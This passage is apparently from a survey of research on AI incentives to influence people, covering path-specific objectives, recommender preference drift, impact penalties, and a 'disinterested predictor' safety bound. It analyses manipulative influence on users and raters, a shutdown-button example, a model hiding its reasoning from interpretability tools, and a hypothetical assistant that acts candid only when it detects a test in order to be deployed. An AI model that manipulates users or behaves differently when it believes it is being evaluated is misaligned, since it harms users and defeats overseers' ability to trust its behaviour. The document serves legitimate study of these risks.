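| C | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

In either population, a trial would find that two thirds of users stay when given the usual feed and one third stay when given the new one. The path-specific score of the new feed is the share of users who would stay when given the new feed and would also have become interested under the usual one. No users in population 1 meet both conditions, so the score is 0. In population 2, type A users do, so the score is 1/3. No trial can distinguish the two populations, because nobody can spend the same evening with both feeds.

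The problem would disappear if the effects added up. Suppose the app earned half a point if a user stayed and another half if the user was interested. The score would then be ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ½ in both populations. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are such an exception.

A designer might try to avoid the problem by cutting fewer arrows. Avin and colleagues show that every measurable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action itself. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) expresses this as a rule that each arrow out of the action may carry only one value of the action. In the app example, the designer could cut any direct arrow from the feed to political interest but keep the arrow from staying to interest. The score would be measurable, but the path feed → staying → interest → reward would remain, so the incentive would return.

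*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) extend the estimation of path-specific effects to cases with hidden variables, but the effects they estimate hold the recanting witness at a single level throughout, which corresponds to the smaller cut. Effects that need two levels at once generally still cannot be estimated without stronger assumptions, according to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026).

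### What a simulator adds

In a simulator, the same user *can* spend the same evening twice. The designer can calculate the score in four steps:

1. Fix all the random draws.
2. Run the simulation under the baseline and record how the delicate state develops.
3. Run it again with the same draws and the candidate action, but replace the delicate state with the recorded values.
4. Use the reward from the second run as the score.

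This gives an exact answer for the simulated world. But a simulator built from trial data could use either of the two populations, since both fit the data perfectly. Its answer would then depend on which population the designer assumed. If the designer instead drew the delicate state separately, as if a user's behavior under one feed were unrelated to their behavior under the other, the score would be ⅓ × ⅔ = 2/9, which is wrong for both populations.

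Farquhar and colleagues accept that such estimates will sometimes be inaccurate. An inaccurate estimate can make the system choose a worse action, but they point out that all of their approximations still remove the incentive to influence Z, because none of them lets the action affect the assumed value of the delicate state.

The designer also has to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult for something like a belief, and has to decide which parts of the state are delicate and which are robust. If the designer classifies a user's mood as robust, the system may still gain by making the user anxious.

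### Earlier remedies as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to choosing a delicate state and a baseline.

| Proposal | Delicate state | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | Fixed at its present value |
| Reward based on predicted clicks | The user's opinions | Fixed at their original value |
| Feedback that a safe policy would have received | The reward function | The safe policy |
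| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the score | A second draw from the current policy |
| Ignoring a channel (Taylor) | Any chosen channel | The current policy |
| Context swapping | The users a system has affected | Users from a parallel environment |

This comparison makes it easier to predict where each method will fail. For example, the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks uses a frozen model of the user's preferences. Like any fixed baseline, this model will not update if the user's tastes change for ordinary reasons.

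Context swapping, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains several recommenders in parallel and moves each to a different group of users at every step, so that a recommender does not benefit from changes it has just caused. But each recommender eventually returns to its earlier users, so the incentive to change them is weaker but still present. The groups also become less alike over time, which makes them a poor guide to what would have happened to any one of them.

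Jessica Taylor's proposal, which develops an idea from Chris Olah, is the closest forerunner of the general method. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, considers an action that affects an outcome C partly through a channel B, such as the source code that computes the reward. The system's behaviour is a probability distribution d over actions. To evaluate an alternative distribution d′, Taylor draws two actions:

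v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d determines B, and A′ ~ d′ together with B determines C.

The distribution d is optimal if no distribution d′ has a higher value than d under v_d. The baseline is therefore the system's own behaviour, and the system has to find a distribution that is a best response to itself.

In Taylor's example, an AI system makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. The system gets one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does.

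| Action | Is the button pressed? | Score if the button is held unpressed | Score if the button is held pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. For example, if the system always makes 10 paperclips, the button is always pressed, and with the button held pressed, the system would do better to shut down. The only solution is to shut down immediately half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The button is then pressed half the time, and both actions score 5.

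The system leaves the button alone, as intended, but its actual utility is always 0. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips. When it makes paperclips, somebody presses the button and the paperclips no longer count. The score of 5 comes from combinations of action and button state that never occur. If the designer instead fixed the baseline in advance as "not pressed", the system would make 10 paperclips and leave the button alone. This avoids the need to randomise, though the actual utility would still be 0.

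A commenter on Taylor's post raised another problem. Suppose a coin flip determines whether somebody will press the button, and the system sees the result before choosing whether to make a paperclip or a staple. In this example, with invented numbers, a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed and a staple is worth 2 if it is not. The sensible policy is to follow the coin, which earns 2.5 on average. Under Taylor's rule, the channel comes from a separate draw with its own coin flip, so the coin the system sees is irrelevant, and the system always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average. The path-specific objective avoids this because its baseline starts from the system's actual situation, where the coin has already landed. The system can therefore respond to evidence about the delicate state without having a reason to influence that state.

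*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, proposes a different formula that makes the channel artificially independent of the action. That formula also needs a probability distribution for the channel, so the designer still has to choose a baseline.

### Who decides what is delicate

Farquhar and colleagues leave this choice to the designer and call it a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender simulation, they treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, because they assume it is fine to earn loyalty by providing a good service. Someone worried about addictive apps might treat loyalty as delicate too, and the method would work the same way.

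Treating more of the world as delicate is not always safer. If a tutoring system's designers classed a pupil's understanding as delicate, the system would have no incentive to teach. The signaller in the earlier number game learned nothing useful for the same reason.

Ashton and Franklin object that the method ignores whether users welcome a change in their preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender with a path-specific objective has no incentive to help with this, because it scores every recipe by the tastes its user would have had anyway. Ashton and Franklin conclude that recommenders need to learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. They suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

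This proposal can be combined with a path-specific objective. If a user says they want to learn to like mushrooms, that taste is no longer hard to reward, so the designer can reward progress towards it and keep treating other tastes as delicate. But Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might then try to change the meta-preferences themselves. To prevent this, the designer would have to treat meta-preferences as delicate too and choose a baseline for them. A fixed baseline may be more reasonable for meta-preferences than for preferences, because meta-preferences tend to be more stable. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but probably not their wish to be healthy.

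The designer has to decide which influence is acceptable, because a formal model does not determine this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that the same mathematical model can describe influence that seems desirable if the story about Bob is replaced with a different one. The paper also compares eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Each either rewards questionable influence or is so cautious that, in many settings, it prevents the system from acting.

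## Influence that remains after the incentive is removed

A system with no incentive to change people can still change them. In the example of the plain and persuasive answers, suppose the persuasive answer's quality is 0.8 instead of 0.5 and everything else stays the same.

| | Quality | Gain from opinion shift | Rating | Score with the opinion path cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
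| Persuasive answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The persuasive answer is now the best on quality alone, so an assistant with a path-specific objective gives it. The rater's opinion still shifts as much as before.

The assistant therefore has an *impact incentive* on the rater's opinion. This kind of incentive, which *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) separates from instrumental control, is present on a variable that optimal behaviour changes, whether as a means or as a side effect. "Changes" needs a point of comparison. For a person's preferences, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares the system with one that does nothing. If ξ is the course that the preferences take over time, an objective gives an incentive for influence when

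P(ξ | π\*) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

for every optimal policy π\*, where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

Whether such side effects matter depends on the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if behaviour that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. A path-specific objective gives safe results only if the state is stable. They point out that similar earlier methods assume this without saying so.

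A single harmful example shows that a state is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. A manipulable state is by definition one that some behaviour would harm, so its stability depends on how likely a system is to hit on that behaviour by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is plausible for a reward program isolated from the rest of the world, and for political beliefs, which already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also note that if the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalise them, a recommender that selects only for interest will radicalise them anyway.

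### A correlated variable

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2021) make a stronger objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They argue that a system may keep behaving as if it were manipulating people after its designers have removed the incentive to do so. In their example, a system chooses a new player's first opponent in a mobile game and earns reward when the player buys equipment. It can choose a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive, the designers reward the system for what the player would buy if the player still ranked the weapons as before the match.

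This works if the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, and only the player's ranking of the two swords differs. If that ranking is held at its original value, the player buys the cheaper sword whichever opponent they face, so the system gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

Suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an opponent also teaches the player how to use that opponent's weapon, so the players who overrate the mace are the ones who have learned to use it. The table adds invented prices of 5 for the longsword and 20 for the mace.

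| Player has learned to use | Player's ranking | Actual spending | Prediction if ranking drives purchases | Prediction if knowledge drives purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mace | Original | Never observed | 5 | 20 |

The new objective scores a match against the mace using the last row. Both prediction rules fit the data perfectly, but under the second the system still predicts a score of 20 and keeps sending newcomers to lose against the mace. As with the click predictor trained on ordinary users, one variable acts as a proxy for another.

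A few real players might fall into the last row, but they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on the artist's behaviour.

Everitt replied that a system can still affect a variable as a side effect when it has no incentive to control it, especially if the variable is statistically related to the system's utility. He said the concept of a control incentive is meant to cover only what the system uses as a means. Armstrong answered that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the player. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

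The two examples involve different failures, and the graphical criterion detects neither. In the example with a quality of 0.8, every prediction is correct and more data would change nothing. In the mace example, the system may be wrong about a case it has never seen, and the company could correct this by teaching some players to use a mace without first having them lose to one.

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, gave an example in which the method does help. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and a user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

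| Five posts about | Average clicks | Average clicks predicted with opinions held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises clicks shows pandas, whereas one that ignores its effect on opinions shows cats. Holtman concludes that making a system ignore this effect leads it to put less effort into changing people's opinions. The method offers no protection if every available post changes opinions, because the system has to show one of them.

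Holtman also suggested holding the player's knowledge of the game at its original value, as with the ranking. This would deal with the mace, but each variable held this way makes the system less able to increase sales. If enough variables are held, the system might do no better than choosing opponents at random.

### Drift in a simulated recommender

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simulation in which a recommender can improve its predictions either by learning what its users like or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The paper distinguishes an incentive that is *present*, because some behaviour would improve performance, from one that the training method *reveals*, so that the system learns to act on it.

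In one test, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. By cooperating, the learner gives up half a point now and gains an extra point in the next round. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with plain training it almost never did. But many learners cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points when selection took place, so their habit of cooperating spread.

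In the recommender simulation, users click on articles according to their interests. The simulation is built so that users who get good recommendations return more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and also made users' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with it changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

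Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in this simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They ran each method with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps per run. They treated users' interests as the delicate state, and the path-specific objective changed only the score that decides which recommenders get copied.

| Method | Interests assumed when scoring | Change in users' interests |
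|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Actual interests | More than with any of the three baselines |
| Fixed baseline | Interests at the start | Reduced |
| State baseline | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step | Reduced |
| Policy baseline | Interests that random recommendations would produce | Reduced slightly more |
| Context swapping | Actual interests, with recommenders moved between groups of users | Less at first, more later |
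| Random recommendations, no learning | None | Some |

The three baselines did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and computing them added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed learning, which at first limited how much the recommenders changed their users. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the more accurate recommenders changed their users more.

Interests change under every method because users become more interested in what they see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a user's interest is in sport and 40% in politics. Each article adds two points to its topic, and the simulation then rescales the total to 100%. The split is about 58 to 42 after five articles on each topic, and about 67 to 33 after ten sports articles. Even balanced recommendations alter the user's interests, and an accurate recommender alters them more because it keeps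 showing the user's favourite topic.

This experiment shows that removing the incentive helps but may not be enough. The simulation's designers built in the instability of users' interests, so the experiment doesn't show how stable real people's interests are. Farquhar and colleagues could not measure how much of the remaining change was harmful, since they did not claim to know which interests users ought to have.

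### Penalising change

A designer could discourage side effects with an *impact measure*, which compares what happens when the system acts with what would have happened under some baseline, and subtracts a penalty for the difference. In the example with a quality of 0.8, suppose the penalty is w times the 0.4 shift. The persuasive answer then scores 1.2 − 0.4w, so the assistant answers plainly if w is above 1.25. If w is lower, the assistant still gives the persuasive answer.

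Ward and colleagues point out that an impact measure leaves the instrumental control incentive in place, because the user's preferences still affect the score. The measure also gives the system a reason to hold those preferences at the baseline. Suppose a news app shows a user a few gardening articles and the user takes up gardening. The app can keep showing them, which earns 0.8 clicks a day, or hide them until the interest fades, which earns 0.7. If the impact measure penalizes the new interest by 0.3, showing the articles scores only 0.5, so hiding them is better. An app with a path-specific objective has no such reason to hide them.

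Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive in either direction, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. But nothing then counteracts an echo chamber that forms as a side effect. Ward and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, but acknowledge that this would bring back some of the incentives that the path-specific objective removed.

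A designer has to predict a change in preferences before penalising it. Carroll and colleagues train a model on past interactions to predict such changes by inferring each user's preferences from their choices. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because nobody observes preferences directly.

They then train new recommenders on simulated users. The penalised versions maximise the sum of how engaging the chosen items are under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

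| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender earns the most engagement, but the items people end up choosing have slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalised long-term version gets about 30% less engagement but does far better on the other two measures.

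These results come from training directly on the simulated users. A penalised recommender trained on the learned model did almost as well. But the learned model overestimated engagement under the unpenalised long-term recommender, as measured by users' initial preferences, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so it can be used to choose between them, but not to decide whether one is safe.

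Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users so that a recommender would gain by shifting their tastes. They also warn that penalising every departure from the initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people the same. Using random recommendations as a second standard reduces this problem, but a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues shows that these can change people too.

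### Which self should judge

Both the penalty and the path-specific objective need a standard for judging the system's behaviour, and a person whose preferences change provides several. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for fast food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order a burger. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares objectives that give different answers about whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later preferences.

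| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system accepts an early loss to create preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system can do anything that wins approval later |
| The person at the start | The system holds the person to views they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can still push the person into a life they come to hate |
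| Every person they could become | Often, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

The paper compares standard training from human feedback to the second row, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. It places path-specific objectives in the fourth row. Its example for that row, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He will not pursue it unless his assistant encourages him, and once he is a poet he will hate it. Judged by the ambition he would have kept without the assistant, becoming a poet is a success, so the assistant urges him to become one and then to continue. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he wanted.

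Making the system short-sighted does not reliably prevent harmful influence. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to turn Bob, the user in the paper's earlier example, into a conspiracy theorist, because the benefit comes later. But it has an incentive to show him clickbait, which gets a click now and loses his trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait but would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

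The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function θ that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is expected total reward according to θ. Among these policies, the system chooses one that no other improves on for some θ without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome, as good teaching might be. For Bob, however, it permits only inaction, because his original self objects to every conspiracy post.

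This standard gives a veto to every self the person could become, including one that only a manipulative system would create. A designer could exclude such selves, but would have to decide which changes are legitimate, and the proposal was meant to avoid that decision. The paper questions whether a single correct standard exists, but is still cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

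### A predictor with no stake in its effects

Another approach is to build a system that only makes predictions, without selecting them for their effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound the probability that training such a system produces a dangerous one. Their predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a prior.

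One requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, which informally means that no part of training may reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Population-based training breaks this requirement in the recommender simulation because it copies systems that benefited from changes in their users.

The formal version considers every way σ of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

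Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ, where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y in context x. Training has to respect the same symmetry, so that it does not favour one of two futures that differ only in their labels. The exact Bayesian posterior always meets the condition.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this remaining influence with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of a step up equals the published forecast, but is kept between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the number toward 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above, and its forecasts would still be accurate.

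Consequence-invariance rules this out. Swapping up and down is a valid relabelling, so a predictor that forecasts 3/4 at position 5 must forecast 1/4 at position −5, and that second forecast pushes the number away from 10. The condition still allows a predictor to steer the number towards 0, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It also allows forecasts of 3/4 above 0 and 1/4 below, which have the same symmetry and drive the number further in whichever direction it first moved. A system that made people more extreme in whatever direction they already leaned could have this symmetry too.

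### The bound and its assumptions

In deployment, a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harm.) A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. The Bayesian posterior supplies the probabilities for this test. The theorem is

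P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues sort randomly initialised predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one in a million predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies the share by no more than 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. The proof applies this limit to each band and averages over the bands in which training might end.

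The theorem is therefore only as informative as the estimates of C and R, and neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. If C were a million in this example, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative. Consequence-invariance suggests that C is small, because training then has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors, but it does not prove this, since dangerous predictors might share some other feature that training favours.

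The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, which would be a poor assumption here because a predictor that underestimated slow emotional harm in general could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

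Because the predictor is indifferent to the effects of its forecasts, some decisions about influence also have to be made outside it. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of failing if the published forecast is 90%, and a 10% chance if the forecast is 10%. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the software around the predictor. That software has to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm, but somebody still has to decide which effects count as harm.

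The safety argument also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. This assumption plays much the same role as stability does for path-specific objectives, because it limits the harm done by a system that isn't aiming at anything. Checking each answer separately does not establish that it holds. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, every answer could pass the check while the chance of harm rose from one in a million to about one in 50.

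## What the diagrams assume about a trained system

Bengio and colleagues tried to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous system. The graphical criteria for incentives don't attempt this. They show how an optimal system could gain in a model that somebody has drawn. Predicting what a trained system will do takes four further premises:

- The graph has the right variables and arrows.
- Training produces a system that pursues the utility in the diagram.
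- The node marked as a decision is the part of the system that adapts.
- Any people who appear as players choose in the way the model assumes.

If one of these is false, the analysis may miss a real incentive or report one that has no effect on behaviour.

### Whether the graph is right

A missing arrow can hide an incentive even when the diagram predicts every outcome correctly. Carey gives a minimal example in which a system sets D to 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and the utility is W + D. Choosing 1 yields a utility of 2, but it would yield only 1 if W stayed at 0, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on W. Another modeller could write the utility as 2D and leave out the arrow from W to the utility. Both models predict a utility of 0 for choosing 0 and 2 for choosing 1, but the second has no path through W and therefore no incentive on it.

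Records of choices and results can't show which model is right, because W always equals D. To find out, somebody would have to change W without changing D. If W is a user's opinion, that means changing the opinion without changing the answer the user reads, which is hard.

Wrongly including an arrow is safer than wrongly omitting one. An extra arrow never removes a path, so it can't make the criterion rule out an instrumental control incentive that exists. But a modeller who includes every doubtful arrow will soon be unable to rule out anything.

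The choice of variables matters too, and no algorithm makes it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that whether a variable counts as a decision, a utility or neither depends on which other variables the model includes. If an analyst of the flattering assistant left out the star rating, the user's inflated opinion would look like something the assistant valued for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that represent what they care about, such as a user's preferences. It should also be clear how to measure and set each variable, which is difficult for preferences.

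Two people can also agree on every variable and arrow and still mean different things by the graph. Earlier, an assistant earned a rating predicted by a model of the raters, and the criterion found no incentive on the raters' opinions however that model had learned. Kenton and colleagues show that mechanism nodes reveal the difference. Suppose raters became immune to persuasion and the developers repeated the whole training process:

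| How the predictor learned | Prediction for the persuasive answer, before and after | Prediction for the plain answer | Assistant's answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary ratings | 0.9, then 0.5 | 0.7 | Persuasive, then plain |
| From ratings with the opinion shift removed | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.7 | Plain, then plain |

In the first row, the assistant's policy depends on how persuasion affects people. One arrow runs from the mechanism of the raters' opinions to the mechanism of the predicted rating, and another runs from there to the policy. Kenton and colleagues count this kind of adaptation as goal-directed influence. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only if decisions are the only variables whose mechanisms respond to other mechanisms. A learned reward model often breaks this condition because its formula depends on how people behaved when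 the developers collected the data.

### Whether the system pursues the drawn utility

Everitt and colleagues assume that training finds a policy with the highest expected utility. This assumption is about the trained system's behaviour, but people easily read it as a claim about the system's goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects to that reading. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and argues that reward can shape a system without becoming its goal.

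In policy-gradient learning, the reward determines how strongly each update reinforces whatever computation produced the action. The model doesn't need to observe the reward or have any concept of it. Training on star ratings could therefore produce several kinds of assistant. The three in this invented example all flatter eager users during training, and their behavior differs only when someone tells them that the situation has changed.

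| What the trained assistant pursues | Told that this user gives more stars for candour | Told that this user will think highly of the plan regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Is candid | Is candid, for the extra star |
| Inflated opinions | Flatters | Has no preference |
| Nothing (it praises eager writers out of habit) | Flatters | Flatters |

The diagram of the training task is the same for all three assistants, with a path from the answer through the user's opinion to the rating. But only the first assistant has the motive that the diagram would suggest. The instrumental control incentive therefore describes what the training process selects for, rather than a motive in the trained model.

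Kenton and colleagues make a similar distinction. By their definition, an installed thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring. Likewise, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts when its actions have different effects.

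A policy may still adapt to what it reads after training ends. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4 changed its hints once the user had already said "banana", without being retrained. So a developer can't assume either that a trained model has no motives of its own or that its motive is the reward.

The scope of Turner's objection depends on the algorithm. A note added to the essay in 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target of a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The two positions are easier to reconcile for specific designs. An agent does optimise reward if its designers built it to search over plans and score each one with a stored reward function. Many of Everitt and Hutter's agents work this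 way, so their results apply fairly directly to such planners. A language model trained by policy gradients has no such search built in.

### Drawing the selection process

An analyst can also draw a causal diagram of selection itself. A tendency inside the model affects behaviour, behaviour affects reward, and reward affects how much the tendency influences the model that the company releases. A tendency should spread if it produces behaviour that causes training to reinforce that tendency. Such tendencies include a desire for reward and any aim that the system can pursue only if it is selected first. For example, a system that wanted something in the distant future could earn high reward in training in order to be deployed. A collection of narrow habits could earn the same reward if together they covered the situations that came up in training.

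Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares several motives of this sort. Some systems might seek reward over a whole episode, while others seek only the return on a single action. The two kinds behave alike in typical cases, so they are equally useful, and a developer could not tell from ordinary behaviour which kind training had produced. However, the post suggests that the second kind might be less likely to try to take over.

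This wider diagram also corrects the utility node. Suppose a company discards any model that it catches flattering test users. An assistant whose goal is to earn stars will flatter users in a test that offers stars, and the company will discard it. An assistant whose goal is to be released will be candid whenever its inputs suggest a test. The star rating alone would not predict which assistant the company keeps, because the company's screening also selects the model. Population-based training had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, because it rewarded learners for benefits that their immediate reward left out.

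The result depends on which behaviours the model tries during training, as well as on selection. Training can't reinforce behaviour the model never tries, and a model that starts out imitating human text may try candour far more often than manipulation. An incentive can therefore be present throughout training without producing the behaviour it favours.

An observer also cannot always infer the motive afterwards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on what the agent might do in an unfamiliar environment. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone. More records of how the three assistants behave with ordinary eager users would never distinguish them.

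### Which part of the system decides

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They turn this into a test that finds the decisions and utilities in a causal model. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the opposite direction one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it chooses left.

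The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and lets the mouse learn before recording its policy:

1. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse goes left. Its policy depends on the mechanism that determines whether it gets cheese.
2. If the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, it also changes direction. Its policy depends on the mechanism for its position.
3. If the chance of cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. It cared about position only as a means, so position is not a utility.
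4. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, it stops responding to where the cheese is. It was adapting because of what its choice led to, so the choice is a decision.

The response to the cheese doesn't depend on anything further downstream, which makes getting the cheese a utility.

Ward and colleagues apply the same idea to a neural network. If a diagram includes both the network's output and the internal activity that produces it, only the internal activity can be the decision, though the output may seem the natural choice. If raters rewarded different answers and the developers retrained the network, its weights and activations would change, but the output would still follow from the activations in the same way. So only the mechanism of the internal activity responds to the raters.

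The earlier finding that a system may gain by hiding its reasoning from an interpretability tool depends on treating the system's internals as the decision. If the analyst marks the output as the decision instead, the internals come before it, so no path runs from the decision to the tool's reading, and the criterion wrongly rules out the incentive to hide reasoning. The output would also be the decision in a diagram that leaves out the internals.

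The test also clears up a version of Christiano's puzzle about learned estimates of reward. In an actor-critic system, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. A diagram with the critic as its only agent shows no incentive to influence the environment, since the critic's utility depends only on its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues' test identifies two agents with different utilities, so the single-player criterion doesn't apply. If the analyst leaves out the critic and treats the system as one agent, the diagram shows the expected incentive to influence the environment. Kenton and colleagues say the two-agent version needs a new concept of incentive that captures the influence actor and critic exert together.

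Kenton and colleagues prove that the test recovers the correct game under five assumptions, including that every player responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can alter any mechanism. The test fails on an assistance game, where it merges the human and the robot into one agent because they share a utility. For a large model, each change to the raters' behaviour would require another training run, so outside simulations the test will mostly be a thought experiment. It is still useful, since many of its answers follow from knowing which parts of a system training can change.

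### Whether people choose as the model assumes

In a game, the prediction also depends on how the human picks a policy. Hammond and colleagues model this explicitly by giving each decision a *rationality relation*, which specifies the policies a player might choose given the other players' policies and the game's mechanisms. If every player makes one decision and the relations allow only best responses, the possible outcomes are the Nash equilibria. The relations can also allow any policy within some margin of the best, or even random choice.

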